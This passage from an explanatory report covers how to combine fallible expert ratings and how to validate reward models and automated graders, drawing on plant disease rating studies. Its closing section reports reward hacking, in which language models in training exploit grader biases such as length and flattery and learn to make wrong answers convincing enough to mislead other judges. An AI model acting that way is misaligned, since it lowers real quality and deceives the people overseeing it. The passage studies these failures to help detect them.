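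In *Building better AI benchmarks*, Korn and Welty (2026) conclude from this work that the usual one to five raters per item are often too few and that researchers often need more than ten. The table supports this for distributions but not for majority votes, where one rater was usually enough. Three to five raters therefore seem to be more than necessary for most majority votes but often too few for distributions.

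The very high numbers of ratings per item warrant some scepticism. At 120 ratings per item, a budget of 1,000 covers only eight items, and few developers would judge a chatbot on so few conversations. The simulated models also labelled each item as many times as the people did, so some of the benefit may come from sampling the models more often, which costs far less than hiring raters.

The simulation also treated all ratings as independent, although a real rater's habits affect all of their ratings. In *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) therefore resampled real raters and kept track of who gave each rating. In one collection, the same 123 people had rated all 350 chatbot conversations. Keeping track of them raised the best number of raters per item from 40 to 100 on one measure comparing distributions. In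 the toxicity data, the same people had rated all 20 comments in a batch. Taking the batches into account raised the required number of ratings from 500 to 1,000 on some measures and to 2,500 on others.

A harsh group of raters shifts the scores of its whole batch, much as the fungicide trial's raters shifted those of their plots. Mixing raters across batches should help, though Pandita and colleagues did not test this. They also did not use specialist panels, and very few developers could hire 40 psychiatrists.

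Adding raters also helps less as their number grows. *KαLOS finds Consensus*, a 2026 study of image annotation, varied the number of simulated annotators from 2 to 18. Its agreement score rose steeply with the first few annotators and much more slowly beyond six to eight. The score was noticeably lower when the annotators were split between two opposing schools of similar size, even with more annotators.

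For training a reward model, it seems sensible to collect one rating on most pairs of answers and have every rater judge a shared subset of perhaps 200 pairs. A reward model learns from many pairs, so random errors in the ratings partly cancel, as they do when raters assess disease on many leaves. The shared subset shows how far the raters agree and whether any of them consistently rates differently from the rest.

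### What averaging removes

Suppose that three raters estimate the same leaves and are on average 8, 5 and 2 points too high. Each rater's estimates also scatter randomly with a standard deviation of 6. A rater's typical (root mean square) error is the square root of the squared bias plus the squared scatter, which gives 10.0, 7.8 and 6.3 points, or 8.2 for the group. Averaging the three estimates reduces the scatter to 6 / √3, or 3.5 points, but leaves the mean bias of 5:

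√(5² + 3.5²) = 6.1

| Method | Typical error (points) |
|---|---|
| One rater, chosen at random | 8.2 |
| Average of 3 raters | 6.1 |
| Average of 10 raters with the same mean bias | 5.3 |
| Average of 100 raters with the same mean bias | 5.0 |
| Average of 3 raters after correcting each one's bias | 3.5 |

Averaging all three raters' estimates is barely more accurate than using the best rater alone, and averaging even a hundred uncorrected raters is less accurate than averaging three corrected ones. To correct a rater, a researcher has them estimate the severity of leaves whose true severity is known, then subtracts their average error from their later estimates. Thirty leaves are enough here, because the remaining uncertainty about the raters' biases would raise the error only from 3.46 to 3.52 points.

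The correction works only while the biases stay the same, and the pecan raters showed that biases can change from one set of images to the next. It also needs known values. Without them, a developer can still adjust the raters to a common average if each has rated a random mix of items. This adjustment helps when different people rate different items, because it removes the differences between strict and lenient raters. In the example, however, all three raters would then be 5 points too high, and their average would be no more accurate than before.

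### How many raters make a reliable average

Without actual values, a developer can calculate how reliable an average is but not how accurate. The Spearman-Brown formula predicts the reliability of an average of k raters from the reliability R of one:

reliability of the average = kR / (1 + (k − 1)R)

In the mental health study, the single-rater ICC was 0.269 with all eight factors pooled. For three raters, the formula gives

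3 × 0.269 / (1 + 2 × 0.269) = 0.525

Five raters would reach a reliability of 0.65, and eleven would reach 0.8. The boundaries factor, with an ICC of 0.087, would need 42 raters to reach 0.8. Eleven is probably too few for a typical factor as well, because the pooled figure also includes differences between the factors, such as generally higher scores for harm than for empathy. The average ICC within a factor is about 0.21, which would require 16 raters.

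Wong and Paritosh point out in *k-Rater Reliability* that many researchers use averaged ratings but publish the reliability of a single rater, which understates how reliable their data are. They recommend reporting the reliability of the average. This is fair, as long as nobody takes the higher figure to mean that individual raters agree.

A reliability of 0.8 means that a second panel of eleven, drawn from the same kind of psychiatrists, would produce similar averages. Both panels could still be wrong in the same way. Consider again the leaf raters whom the number of spots misleads. Real differences between leaves contributed a variance of 9, the shared error another 9, and private errors 4. Adding raters reduces only the private errors:

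| Raters | Reliability of the average | Correlation with actual severity |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.82 | 0.64 |
| 3 | 0.93 | 0.68 |
| 10 | 0.98 | 0.70 |
| Unlimited | 1.00 | 0.71 |

### Choosing a combining rule

Methods for combining ratings differ mainly in what they assume about the raters' errors.

| Method | What it needs | When it is justified |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | Ratings that are amounts, not class numbers | Errors are mostly random |
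| Median or majority vote | Nothing more | Some ratings may be gross slips |
| Dropping outliers | Evidence of a mistake other than disagreement | Someone typed 95 instead of 9.5 |
| Weighting by accuracy | Test items with known answers | Some raters are much more accurate than others |
| Correcting each rater's line | Known values across the whole range | Biases differ between raters but stay stable |
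| Inferring quality from agreement | Ratings that can be compared across raters | Most raters are better than chance and their errors are unrelated |
| Separate models | Many ratings from each rater or group | Views differ consistently |
| Keeping the distribution | Ideally more than ten ratings per item | The spread of opinion matters |

Soybean leaf 14, with its actual severity of 23.6 percent and ratings of 19, 10, 9 and 10, shows how much the choice can matter:

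| Method | Result (%) |
|---|---|
| Mean | 12.0 |
| Median | 10.0 |
| Mean after dropping the rating farthest from the others | 9.7 |
| Mean weighted by accuracy | 11.8 |
| Mean after correcting each rater's line | 16.8 |

Dropping the outlier gives the worst result because the other three raters shared an error, which made the most accurate rating the outlier. Weighting the raters based on their typical error over all 20 leaves hardly helps, because rater 3, the best overall, happened to do badly here.

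Correcting each rater's line comes closest. This method adjusts both the level and the spread of a rater's estimates to match those of the actual values. Rater 1's average was 10.1 percent when the actual average was 16.5, and the scale shift was 0.73, so the rating of 19 becomes

16.5 + (19 − 10.1) / 0.73 = 28.7

The combined estimate is still almost seven points too low, and even this result makes the correction look more accurate than it is, because leaf 14 was one of the leaves used to calculate it.

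Developers of reward models drop outlying ratings. For *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), a set of human preferences for training such models, Zhilin Wang and colleagues at NVIDIA had several annotators compare each pair of answers on a scale from −3 to 3. They averaged the three most similar ratings and rounded the result. They discarded pairs for which even these three ratings were more than two points apart.

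If five annotators give −1, −1, 2, 2 and 3, this rule keeps the 2, 2 and 3 and records a 2, while the mean of all five is 1. Dropping the two low ratings helps if those annotators misread the answers, but if they noticed an error that the others missed, it removes the only evidence of that error. Agreement among the remaining ratings will also look high because the rule selects for it. Publishing the original ratings alongside the combined ones would let others try a different rule.

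The median protects against slips without anyone having to decide which ratings to remove. For ratings of 12, 14 and 95, the median is 14 and the mean is about 40. But the median has more random error. With three raters and normally distributed errors, its variance is about a third larger than the mean's. The median can also be biased when raters occasionally overestimate by a lot. In the simulated citrus canker ratings, the mean estimate for a leaf with 10 percent disease was correct, but the median was about 9 percent.

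Kraus and Kroll also describe settling disagreements by having the raters discuss them or by asking another annotator to break the tie. Discussion may bring out a fact that one expert overlooked, but it can also favour the most confident person, so raters should record their independent ratings beforehand. With a tie-breaker, one person decides the most contested items, which is hard to justify unless that person is better informed than the others.

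Weighting helps most when raters differ widely. If three unbiased raters have a scatter of 3, 6 and 12 points, their plain average is typically off by 4.6 points, which is worse than the best rater alone. Weighting each rating by 1 / scatter² reduces the error to 2.6 points. For choices between two answers, the weight is ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is how often the rater is right. A rater who is right 90% of the time gets a weight of 2.2, and one who is right 70% of the time gets 0.85. The 90% rater should therefore outweigh two 70% raters who both disagree, as long as the raters' errors are unrelated. But weights estimated from short tests are uncertain, so it's better to weight raters equally if they perform about equally well.

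### Inferring quality from agreement

In 1979 the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a way to estimate raters' error rates without knowing any correct answers. It can start from the majority label for each item and calculate how often each rater disagrees with it. It then estimates the most probable labels, giving more weight to raters who seem accurate, and repeats both steps until the results stop changing.

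A simple case shows why this is possible. Three raters answer yes-or-no questions, and their mistakes are unrelated and equally likely in both directions. Raters A and B agree 74% of the time, A and C 66%, and B and C 62%. If A is right with probability p, then

2p − 1 = √((2 × 0.74 − 1) × (2 × 0.66 − 1) / (2 × 0.62 − 1)) = 0.8

so A is right 90% of the time. The same calculation gives 80% for B and 70% for C. All of this comes from agreement alone, but the square root could also be −0.8. In that case the raters would be right only 10%, 20% and 30% of the time, and they would agree exactly as often. The data cannot rule this out, so the method has to assume that most raters are better than chance.

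The method can go badly wrong when raters' mistakes are related. Suppose that A and B are each right 70% of the time and always give the same answer, perhaps because they trained together, while C is independent and right 90% of the time. C then agrees with each of them 66% of the time. The formula gives A and B an estimated accuracy of 100%, and C, the best of the three, only 66%. Leaf raters often share errors, so a developer should test such estimates on items with planted mistakes before relying on them.

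### Trusting, ignoring or inverting an expert

Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, estimate the reliability of experts while training a reward model. Their method adds a trust value t for each expert to the Bradley-Terry formula:

P = 1 / (1 + e^(t(b − a)))

If answer A scores two points higher than the other answer, an expert with a trust of 1 chooses it 88% of the time, one with a trust of 0 chooses at random, and one with a trust of −1 chooses it 12% of the time. During training, trust rises for experts whose choices fit the learned scores and drops below zero for those who consistently choose the lower-scoring answer. When an expert's trust is negative, the model learns the reverse of their choices. The experts don't need to judge the same pairs, because all their choices train one shared model.

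Reversing every score and every trust value leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so the model could learn the opposite of what people want. The researchers try to prevent this by starting with all scores at zero and all experts equally trusted, which makes the first training step resemble a majority vote. They tested this on simulated experts, of whom some were reliable, some chose at random, and some were adversarial and tended to choose the worse option. The table shows how often the model learned the right direction in 200 runs:

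| Experts | Large random starting scores | Scores starting at zero |
|---|---|---|
| 3 reliable, 1 random | 18% | 100% |
| 3 reliable, 1 adversarial | 36% | 100% |
| 1 reliable, 3 adversarial | 62.5% | 0% |

In a larger test with ten experts, starting at zero succeeded about 99% of the time when reliable experts outnumbered adversarial ones. When adversarial experts were the majority, the model treated their ratings as reliable and inverted the ratings of the reliable experts.

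The method also worked when its learned reward was used to train simulated robots. With one adversarial expert among four, a robot learned to sweep an object into place with about 85% success, while a standard method that weighted all experts equally almost never succeeded. In a walking task with two reliable experts, two random and one adversarial, the new method reached a score of about 950. A version based on Dawid and Skene's approach levelled off at about 850 and later dropped to roughly 700.

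These results are impressive for experts who deliberately give wrong answers, but few psychiatrists or lawyers do that. An expert who keeps disagreeing with the majority more likely has a different view or is avoiding a mistake the others share. Suppose that three of four raters prefer longer answers and the fourth dislikes padding. On pairs that differ mainly in length, the method would treat the fourth rater as adversarial and count their choices as votes for the longer answers. Inverting someone's ratings makes sense if they read the scale backwards, which a developer can usually find out by asking.

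### Keeping views or votes apart

When experts hold stable, defensible views that conflict, a developer can train a separate reward model for each expert or group. Averaging their ratings can hide how each expert relates one quality to another. In the mental health study, Rater B's scores for empathy and boundaries correlated at 0.90, as if they measured almost the same thing. The correlation was 0.40 for Rater A and 0.05 for Rater C, although C's boundaries scores varied too little to correlate strongly with any other score.

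A separate model for each rater needs more data, since 9,000 choices split among three raters leave 3,000 for each. A shared model with a small adjustment for each rater would need less. Either way, someone must decide which rater's predicted choice to use when the predictions conflict.

Keeping all the votes on each item is simpler, because the Bradley-Terry formula already turns a 7-to-3 split in favour of answer A into a score gap of 0.85 points. Training on the majority label alone would keep pushing the scores further apart, because A would win every time in the data.

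A small panel is an unreliable measure of how opinion is divided. If 70% of all qualified raters would prefer A, a panel of three will be unanimous 37% of the time, and about one in fourteen of those unanimous panels will prefer B. Even with ten raters, the observed share has a margin of error of about 28 percentage points. The votes also include slips and shared mistakes, so a developer who keeps them all still needs retests and planted errors to tell how much of the spread in votes reflects differences of opinion.

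## Validating reward models and automated graders against fallible experts

Developers train a reward model or an automated grader on combined expert ratings, then usually test it by comparing its scores with further ratings from the same kind of expert. Errors in the experts' ratings limit how closely even a perfect grader can match them.

### The ceiling that rater error sets

Suppose each rating is the sum of a common score, the average an unlimited panel of such experts would give, and the rater's own error. The reliability R is the share of the variance in ratings that comes from the common score. A grader that predicted the common score perfectly would have a correlation of √R with individual ratings.

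In the mental health study by Jafari and colleagues, R was 0.269 for one psychiatrist and 0.525 for the average of three. A perfect predictor of the common score would therefore have a correlation of 0.52 with single ratings and 0.72 with the averages. On the boundaries factor, R was 0.087, so the correlation with single ratings would be 0.29. These figures count a psychiatrist's general strictness as error, so they apply when different psychiatrists rate different answers. If one psychiatrist rated all the answers, the highest possible correlation would be somewhat higher.

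Two psychiatrists' ratings correlate at about 0.27 on the same basis. A grader that also correlated at 0.27 with single ratings could fairly be called as good as an expert, but a single expert is a weak standard here. Dividing 0.27 by √R, where R is the agreement between experts (0.269 before rounding), gives the grader's correlation with the common score, which is only 0.52. A grader that reached 0.45 against single ratings would have a correlation of 0.87 with the common score, so √R is a more useful benchmark than R itself. The division needs a good estimate of R, because one that is too low by chance can push the result above 1.

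The common score also includes any error the experts share. In the example of leaf raters misled by the number of spots, a program that measured the diseased area perfectly would have a correlation of only 0.64 with a single rater, while a program that reproduced the raters' error would reach 0.90. A developer who judged the programs by agreement with the raters would reject the accurate one.

### Agreement in current evaluations

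Evaluations of AI answers now often report both how well experts agree with each other and how well an automated grader agrees with them. For HealthBench, which OpenAI published in 2025, Borgohain and Mariathas give both figures as F1 scores. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a rater misses a pass or gives one wrongly. The version used here averages the F1 for passes and the F1 for failures, so that the rarer verdict counts equally.

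Two benchmarks from November 2026 provide newer figures. *JHealthBench-L* (Hisada, Orimo and colleagues, 2026) adapted 79 HealthBench consultations to Japanese medicine and tested nine automated graders against physicians. In *MKA* (Singh, Yogin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, three experts and an AI grader checked reports, spreadsheets and other professional work from 50 tasks.

| Source | What experts judged | Experts with each other | Grader with experts |
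|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench, in Borgohain and Mariathas | Whether a medical answer met a criterion | F1 of 0.57 to 0.73, depending on theme | F1 of 0.71 |
| Patwardhan and colleagues | Which piece of professional work was better | 71% | 66% |
| Hisada and colleagues | Whether a medical answer met a criterion | F1 of 0.76 | F1 of 0.80 to 0.85, against a settled reference |
| Singh and colleagues | Whether professional work met a criterion that stated the expected result | 99.8% | 96.2% |

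Patwardhan and colleagues describe their grader as only five points below the experts, though they don't consider it a full substitute for them. The experts agreed with each other 71% of the time, and the grader agreed with them 66% of the time. If every comparison had one right answer and the experts' mistakes were unrelated, each expert would have been right 82% of the time. A perfect grader would then agree with them 82% of the time, 16 points more than this one did. By the same calculation, this grader would have been right about 75% of the time.

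All nine graders in the Japanese study scored higher than the agreement between physicians, but the figures aren't directly comparable because the graders were scored against a reference in which the researchers had settled the physicians' disagreements. Two physicians gave the same verdict on 75.6% of the shared items. On the other 24.4%, one of them matched the settled verdict, since there were only two options. The average physician therefore matched the reference on 75.6 + 12.2, or about 88%, of items. F1 isn't quite the same measure as a percentage, and the physicians had an advantage because their own verdicts went into the reference, but the graders still don't seem to have outperformed them.

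In the DeepMind study, the experts agreed almost perfectly, so the grader's disagreements with them are probably its own mistakes. At its disagreement rate of 3.8%, a task with 71 criteria, the benchmark's average, would contain two or three wrong verdicts. The experts agreed so closely partly because each criterion stated the expected value or property. Singh and colleagues also limited the test to the more heavily weighted criteria. The 99.8% agreement means that the experts read the criteria in the same way, but the accuracy of the expected values depends on the expert who wrote them and the colleague who reviewed them.

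Raw percentages can exaggerate agreement when most verdicts are the same. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) gives the example of two raters who each pass 90 of 100 items and agree on 90. They would agree on 82 by chance alone, so kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.44. HealthBench physicians passed 77% of answers and disagreed on 22.5% of cases, which gives a kappa of roughly 0.36.

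A developer's test may also be too easy to pass. In *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026), three senior physicians graded 159 answers. The researchers compared each physician with the other two, and a fourth settled disagreements. They accepted the automated grader if its F1 was no lower than the physicians' lower quartile, or if its 95% interval included the physicians' average. The second condition makes a small test easier to pass, because fewer answers produce a wider interval. Requiring the lower end of the interval to exceed a fixed minimum would be safer.

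An automated grader can pass even more easily when the test is whether experts approve of its grades. In *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026), experts scored answers to business cases and then reviewed the automated grading. They judged 96% of it acceptable or mainly acceptable, yet the automated scores correlated with their own at only 0.54, close to the agreement between experts. *SoK* (2026), a review of automated grading in law, found that few benchmarks report how well their human graders agree. Several report how well AI judges agree with each other but not with people, and one validated its grader on three scripts that had all passed.

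Agreement with experts can leave a grader's accuracy very uncertain when nobody knows the right answers. Kaul and Khurshid (2026), in *Position*, examined 5,105 HealthBench items on whether an answer was factually correct. Two clinicians and the automated grader, GPT-4.1, had judged each item, and all three agreed on 66.2% of them. The published agreement is consistent with two very different cases. If all three were right on the items where they agreed and the grader was wrong on all the others, the grader's accuracy would be 66.2% and the clinicians' about 88%. If the grader was right on all the others too, its accuracy would be 100% and the clinicians' 78.5%.

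These are extreme cases, and the truth is very likely somewhere between them. Applying the method of inferring accuracy from agreement to the same counts puts the grader's accuracy at about 90% and the clinicians' at about 86%. But that method assumes the grader and the clinicians make unrelated mistakes, and a language model trained on medical texts may well share mistakes with clinicians who learned from similar texts.

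### Whether rater error changes the conclusion

Imperfect ratings can still show whether a fungicide works. In a 2015 study, Bock and colleagues had four raters assess wheat leaves from treated and untreated plots in two seasons and compared their estimates with image analysis. Concordance coefficients ranged from 0.986 to 0.999 for rater 1, but from 0.205 to 0.936 for raters 3 and 4. For three of the four raters, average severity differed significantly from the image analysis. Yet every rater's estimates distinguished treated plots from untreated ones (p ≤ 0.002).

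The difference between spraying and not spraying was probably large enough for inaccurate raters to notice. They are more likely to miss a real difference between two products that are nearly as good as each other. In *Effects of rater bias and assessment method on disease severity estimation*, Chiang, Bock and colleagues (2016) simulated comparisons between two treatments with biased and unbiased raters, using percentages and three rating scales. Bias affected the risk of missing a real difference more than the choice between percentages and scales did, which the researchers had not expected.

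Bias can hide a difference by shrinking it. If a rater who overestimates light disease rates 5 percent disease as 9 percent and 10 percent as 12 percent, a difference of five points becomes three. With the same scatter in the ratings, the trial would need about 2.8 times as many leaves to detect the difference.

A comparison between two AI systems can go wrong in another way, because the systems may differ in exactly the feature that misleads the raters. Suppose that system A gives the better answer to 60% of prompts, but system B always writes longer answers. In the table, one group of experts makes errors in both directions equally, and the other favours length:

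| | Errors equal in both directions | Errors that favour length |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of choosing A when A is better | 82% | 70% |
| Chance of choosing B when B is better | 82% | 92% |
| Choices that are correct | 82% | 79% |
| Agreement between two experts | 70% | 69% |
| A's share of wins | 56% | 45% |

The two groups have almost the same accuracy and internal agreement, but the second group ranks the wrong system higher. Random errors only increase the number of comparisons needed to detect A's lead, from 190 to about 480. With the second group, more comparisons would only make the developer more confident in the wrong result. Fungicide trials are less prone to this problem, unless a product changes the number of spots without changing the diseased area.

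The Japanese study by Hisada and colleagues gives a real example of errors that affect some systems more than others. It evaluated 18 language models twice, once with a machine translation of the HealthBench material and once with the version physicians had adapted. In the translation, the criteria for one chest pain case gave points for listing Brazil's emergency numbers. None of the 54 answers earned those points, but 48 did once the criterion used Japan's number.

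The translated and adapted versions ranked the models similarly overall, with a rank correlation (Kendall's tau) of 0.82, so either would have been enough to separate strong models from weak ones. But most commercial models scored higher with the adapted version, while several other models did not improve. The medical model Weblab-MedLLM led GPT-6.1-Sol by 0.517 to 0.497 with the translated version, but GPT-6.1-Sol led by 0.574 to 0.510 with the adapted one. The adaptation also changed some of the users' messages, so better criteria may not explain the whole reversal.

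A developer can check a conclusion as the wheat researchers did, by repeating the analysis with each expert's ratings separately. If some experts rate system A higher and others rate system B higher, the result depends on who was on the panel. If all of them favour the same system, they may still share a bias, such as a preference for longer answers, so the developer should also compare the systems on prompts where their answers are about equally long. This comparison needs care because a system may write long answers when the question requires them.

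### Checking ratings against outcomes

The oat rust study by Jackson and colleagues compared three ways of measuring disease without treating any of them as the truth. The protective genes it found explained 64% of the variation between plants when disease was measured by the fungus's DNA, 52% when it was measured by image analysis, and 41% when it was measured by visual ratings. Random errors weaken the relation between a measurement and a plant's genes, so the low figure for visual ratings is evidence against them, regardless of how well they agree with the other two measures. Rater error may not explain the whole 23-point gap between DNA and ratings, though, because the amount of fungus differs from the visible damage, and genes might control it more closely.

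*Improved quantification of Fusarium pseudograminearum (Fusarium crown rot) using qPCR measurement* describes three experiments on winter cereals with a similar result. Measurements of fungal DNA in the stubble distinguished plant varieties better than visual ratings of browning at the stem base. The researchers also measured how well each variety kept its yield when infected. A variety may carry a lot of fungus and still yield well, so a breeder has to decide which outcome matters.

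For AI feedback, a later result in the world can play the same part. The following examples are suggestions:

| What experts rate | Possible outcome | Why it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| A change to a program | Whether it works for months without a repair | Nobody may use the faulty part |
| Medical advice | Whether the patient recovers | The patient might have recovered anyway |
| A reply to a customer | Whether the customer has to ask again | The customer may have given up |
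| A prediction about a lawsuit | The court's ruling | Rulings are few and come late |

Kaul and Khurshid argue that medical AI should rely much more on the results of real treatments. Of 789 published evaluations that nominally concerned treatment planning, about 89% did not use patient outcomes as ground truth. They illustrate the danger with a woman whose repeated attacks of pancreatitis stopped after doctors gave her ivacaftor, a drug for cystic fibrosis. They turned her case into a multiple-choice question and applied an existing benchmark's two automated checks, both based on the official drug label. The checks accepted "ineffective" as the correct answer. One patient's recovery is weak evidence for a drug, but the label covers only approved uses and was never meant to show whether the drug works for others.

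Experts may also grade by a different standard from the one they follow in their own work. Kaul and Khurshid analysed the criteria that clinicians had chosen for a newer version of HealthBench. About 86% of the criteria about clinical facts or decisions came directly from a guideline or similar document, but large studies estimate that clinicians follow guidelines only 55% to 60% of the time. Some of this gap is probably bad practice, and some may be good judgement about individual patients. Patient outcomes could help to tell the two apart in a way that comparing ratings with more ratings could not.

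A developer could take several hundred answers whose results are known and calculate how much of the variation in results the expert ratings and the automated scores each explain. An automated grader that agreed poorly with the experts might predict the results better than they did. The developer should assign the answers to users at random, because otherwise users with easy problems may receive one kind of answer more often and make it look effective.

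Choosing an outcome still requires judgement. A customer's return visit is easy to count, but people may return because they like being flattered. In the study of advice about personal conflicts, people rated flattering answers highly, even though those answers made them less willing to make peace. If a developer had checked the ratings against user satisfaction, the two would have agreed and the developer would have missed the harm.

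### A network trained on experts' mildew scores

Plant researchers also train automated graders on expert labels. In *Phenotyping grapevine resistance to downy mildew*, Macia, Possamai and colleagues (2024) used a neural network to score discs cut from grape leaves. Two experts scored 3,449 images on a five-class scale based on both the mildew's spores and the dead spots on the leaf. The researchers trained the network on 2,414 of the images and set aside 518 for the final test.

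The best type of network matched the experts' class on 81.7% of the test images. The version that Macia and colleagues examined in detail was never off by more than one class. They don't report how often the two experts agreed, so it is hard to tell whether 81.7% is close to the best achievable. The same experts labeled both the training and test images, so the test could not reveal mistakes that the network had copied from them.

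A second test used a better reference: an expert's examination of 114 new discs from nine grape varieties under a microscope. The network had only photographs of part of each disc. Six days after infection, the expert's scores and the network's led to the same conclusion for 35 of the 36 pairs of varieties. For the remaining pair, the researchers traced part of the discrepancy to white marks that looked like spores at the photographs' low resolution.

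The network's scores separated the varieties more sharply than the expert's did. In the statistical test for differences between varieties, the F value, which rises as the varieties become easier to tell apart, was 58.5 for the network and 35.0 for the expert. This could mean that the network was more accurate, or only that it was more consistent. On the third day, the network's scores already differed between varieties while the expert's did not, and Macia and colleagues think this was probably because the network had classified water droplets as spores. An automated grader can therefore detect a difference that experts miss either because it is more sensitive or because it is responding to the wrong thing.

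The network scores 2,000 discs in 22 seconds instead of four hours. If it misreads droplets, a breeder can keep the leaves drier or take sharper photographs. The error won't grow by itself, because the leaves don't change in response to their scores.

### Models adapt to their graders

This is where the comparison with plant disease breaks down. A language model in training changes in whatever way raises its score, so it can come to produce more and more of the answers that the reward model overrates. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an AI judge's score as

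score = true quality + bias + noise

Random noise favours no particular kind of answer, but training can steadily increase the bias term. Reward hacking occurs when this increase raises the score while true quality stays the same or falls.

A made-up example shows why an ordinary validation test can miss the problem. Let x be the number of words in an answer beyond the bare minimum, in hundreds. Suppose that extra detail helps at first and then gets in the way, and that raters overvalue length by the same amount throughout:

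quality = 4x − x²

reward = quality + 2x = 6x − x²

| Extra words | Quality | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 100 | 3 | 5 |
| 200 | 4 | 8 |
| 300 | 3 | 9 |

If no answer in the validation set has more than 200 extra words, the reward model orders every pair correctly and its accuracy is 100%, even though it has the raters' full bias. Training then lengthens the answers to 300 extra words, where the reward is highest but the quality has already dropped.

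Real reward models show a similar gap between validation and use. According to *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026), a reward model's accuracy at ranking answers often correlates poorly with the performance of the language model trained on it. Some ranking errors hardly affect training, while others do a lot of damage. The researchers developed accuracy measures that account for this. These usually predicted performance better, but the correlation could still be weak.

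*Rubric Dropout* (2026) tracked this process during training on medical questions. The reward came from rubrics, and the researchers also scored the model separately on questions unlike those used in training. Both scores rose until about step 240, when the separate score peaked at 31.2%. It then fell while the reward kept rising to 72%, and by step 600 the model was worse than at step 240. In a similar run on science questions, the separate score fell 22 points from its peak.

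Better grading of the same criteria does not necessarily solve the problem. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes another medical run, in which a strong grader applied the rubrics during training. Three leading AI models then compared the answers from before and after training. They preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when judging by the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when judging overall quality without it. The researchers explain that training can raise the listed qualities at the expense of unlisted ones, such as factual precision and conciseness. Such a large reversal is hard to dismiss, although the AI judges have biases of their own, so the second figure doesn't measure true quality.

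Reward models can also have biases that their raters lack, so careful, unbiased raters do not guarantee an unbiased model. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) tested preference models, which predict people's choices, on features such as flattery, padding and vagueness. The models' preferences differed from the human majority's in 39.4% of evaluations. On average, the features correlated positively with the models' preferences (+0.36) and slightly negatively with people's (−0.12). The researchers link this to training data in which the features are unevenly distributed between chosen and rejected answers.

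A second AI judge may not expose the problem either. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) reports that a language model trained against a judge can learn to make wrong answers more convincing without making them more accurate, and that these answers can also mislead judges from other model families. They might mislead human experts too, especially those with little time.

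### What to check during training

A single validation at the start isn't enough because the answers change during training. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites work by Gao, Schulman and Hilton on the same decline in quality, and recommends evaluating the final system with human judgements not used in training. It seems better to start this evaluation earlier. Nobody appears to have tested a complete schedule of checks, but the plant and AI evidence suggests what one should contain.

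Hidden items with known answers test the reward model directly. At regular intervals, the developer takes 200 of the language model's current answers, plants an error in a copy of each, and counts how often the reward model scores the original higher. A fall from 90% to 80% would be hard to attribute to chance. Padded or flattering copies can show whether a bias toward length or flattery is growing. The answers have to be current because pairs from the start of training can't show how the reward model scores a style that emerged later. The developer must also keep the test pairs out of the training data.

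Fresh expert judgements can catch faults that nobody thought to plant. Experts who did not supply the original ratings can compare current answers with those of an earlier version, without knowing which is which. They need more time or better sources than the original raters had. Two hundred comparisons give a margin of error of about seven percentage points, enough to detect a clear decline but not a slight one. The highest-scoring answers are worth examining separately, since exploited errors should be most common there.

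The developer can also train the reward model on the new judgements. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), another survey, reports that repeatedly retraining the reward model on updated human feedback slows the divergence between reward and quality, although the gains shrink with each round. The developer should keep some of the new judgements for testing only, because a reward model trained on all of them can't be checked against them.

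Retesting experts on some old pairs in every round shows whether their judgement has changed. It might change, for example, as they get used to a new style. Automated graders need retests as well. When Hisada and colleagues had their grader judge the same answers twice using the same criteria, 7.3% of its verdicts changed. Grading each answer several times would average out some of this noise.

The developer should decide before training what result will stop it, because a rising reward makes it tempting to continue. If training runs too long, the developer can return to a saved earlier version of the language model. In the medical run with the separate score, the version to keep was from around step 240, although later versions had higher rewards.
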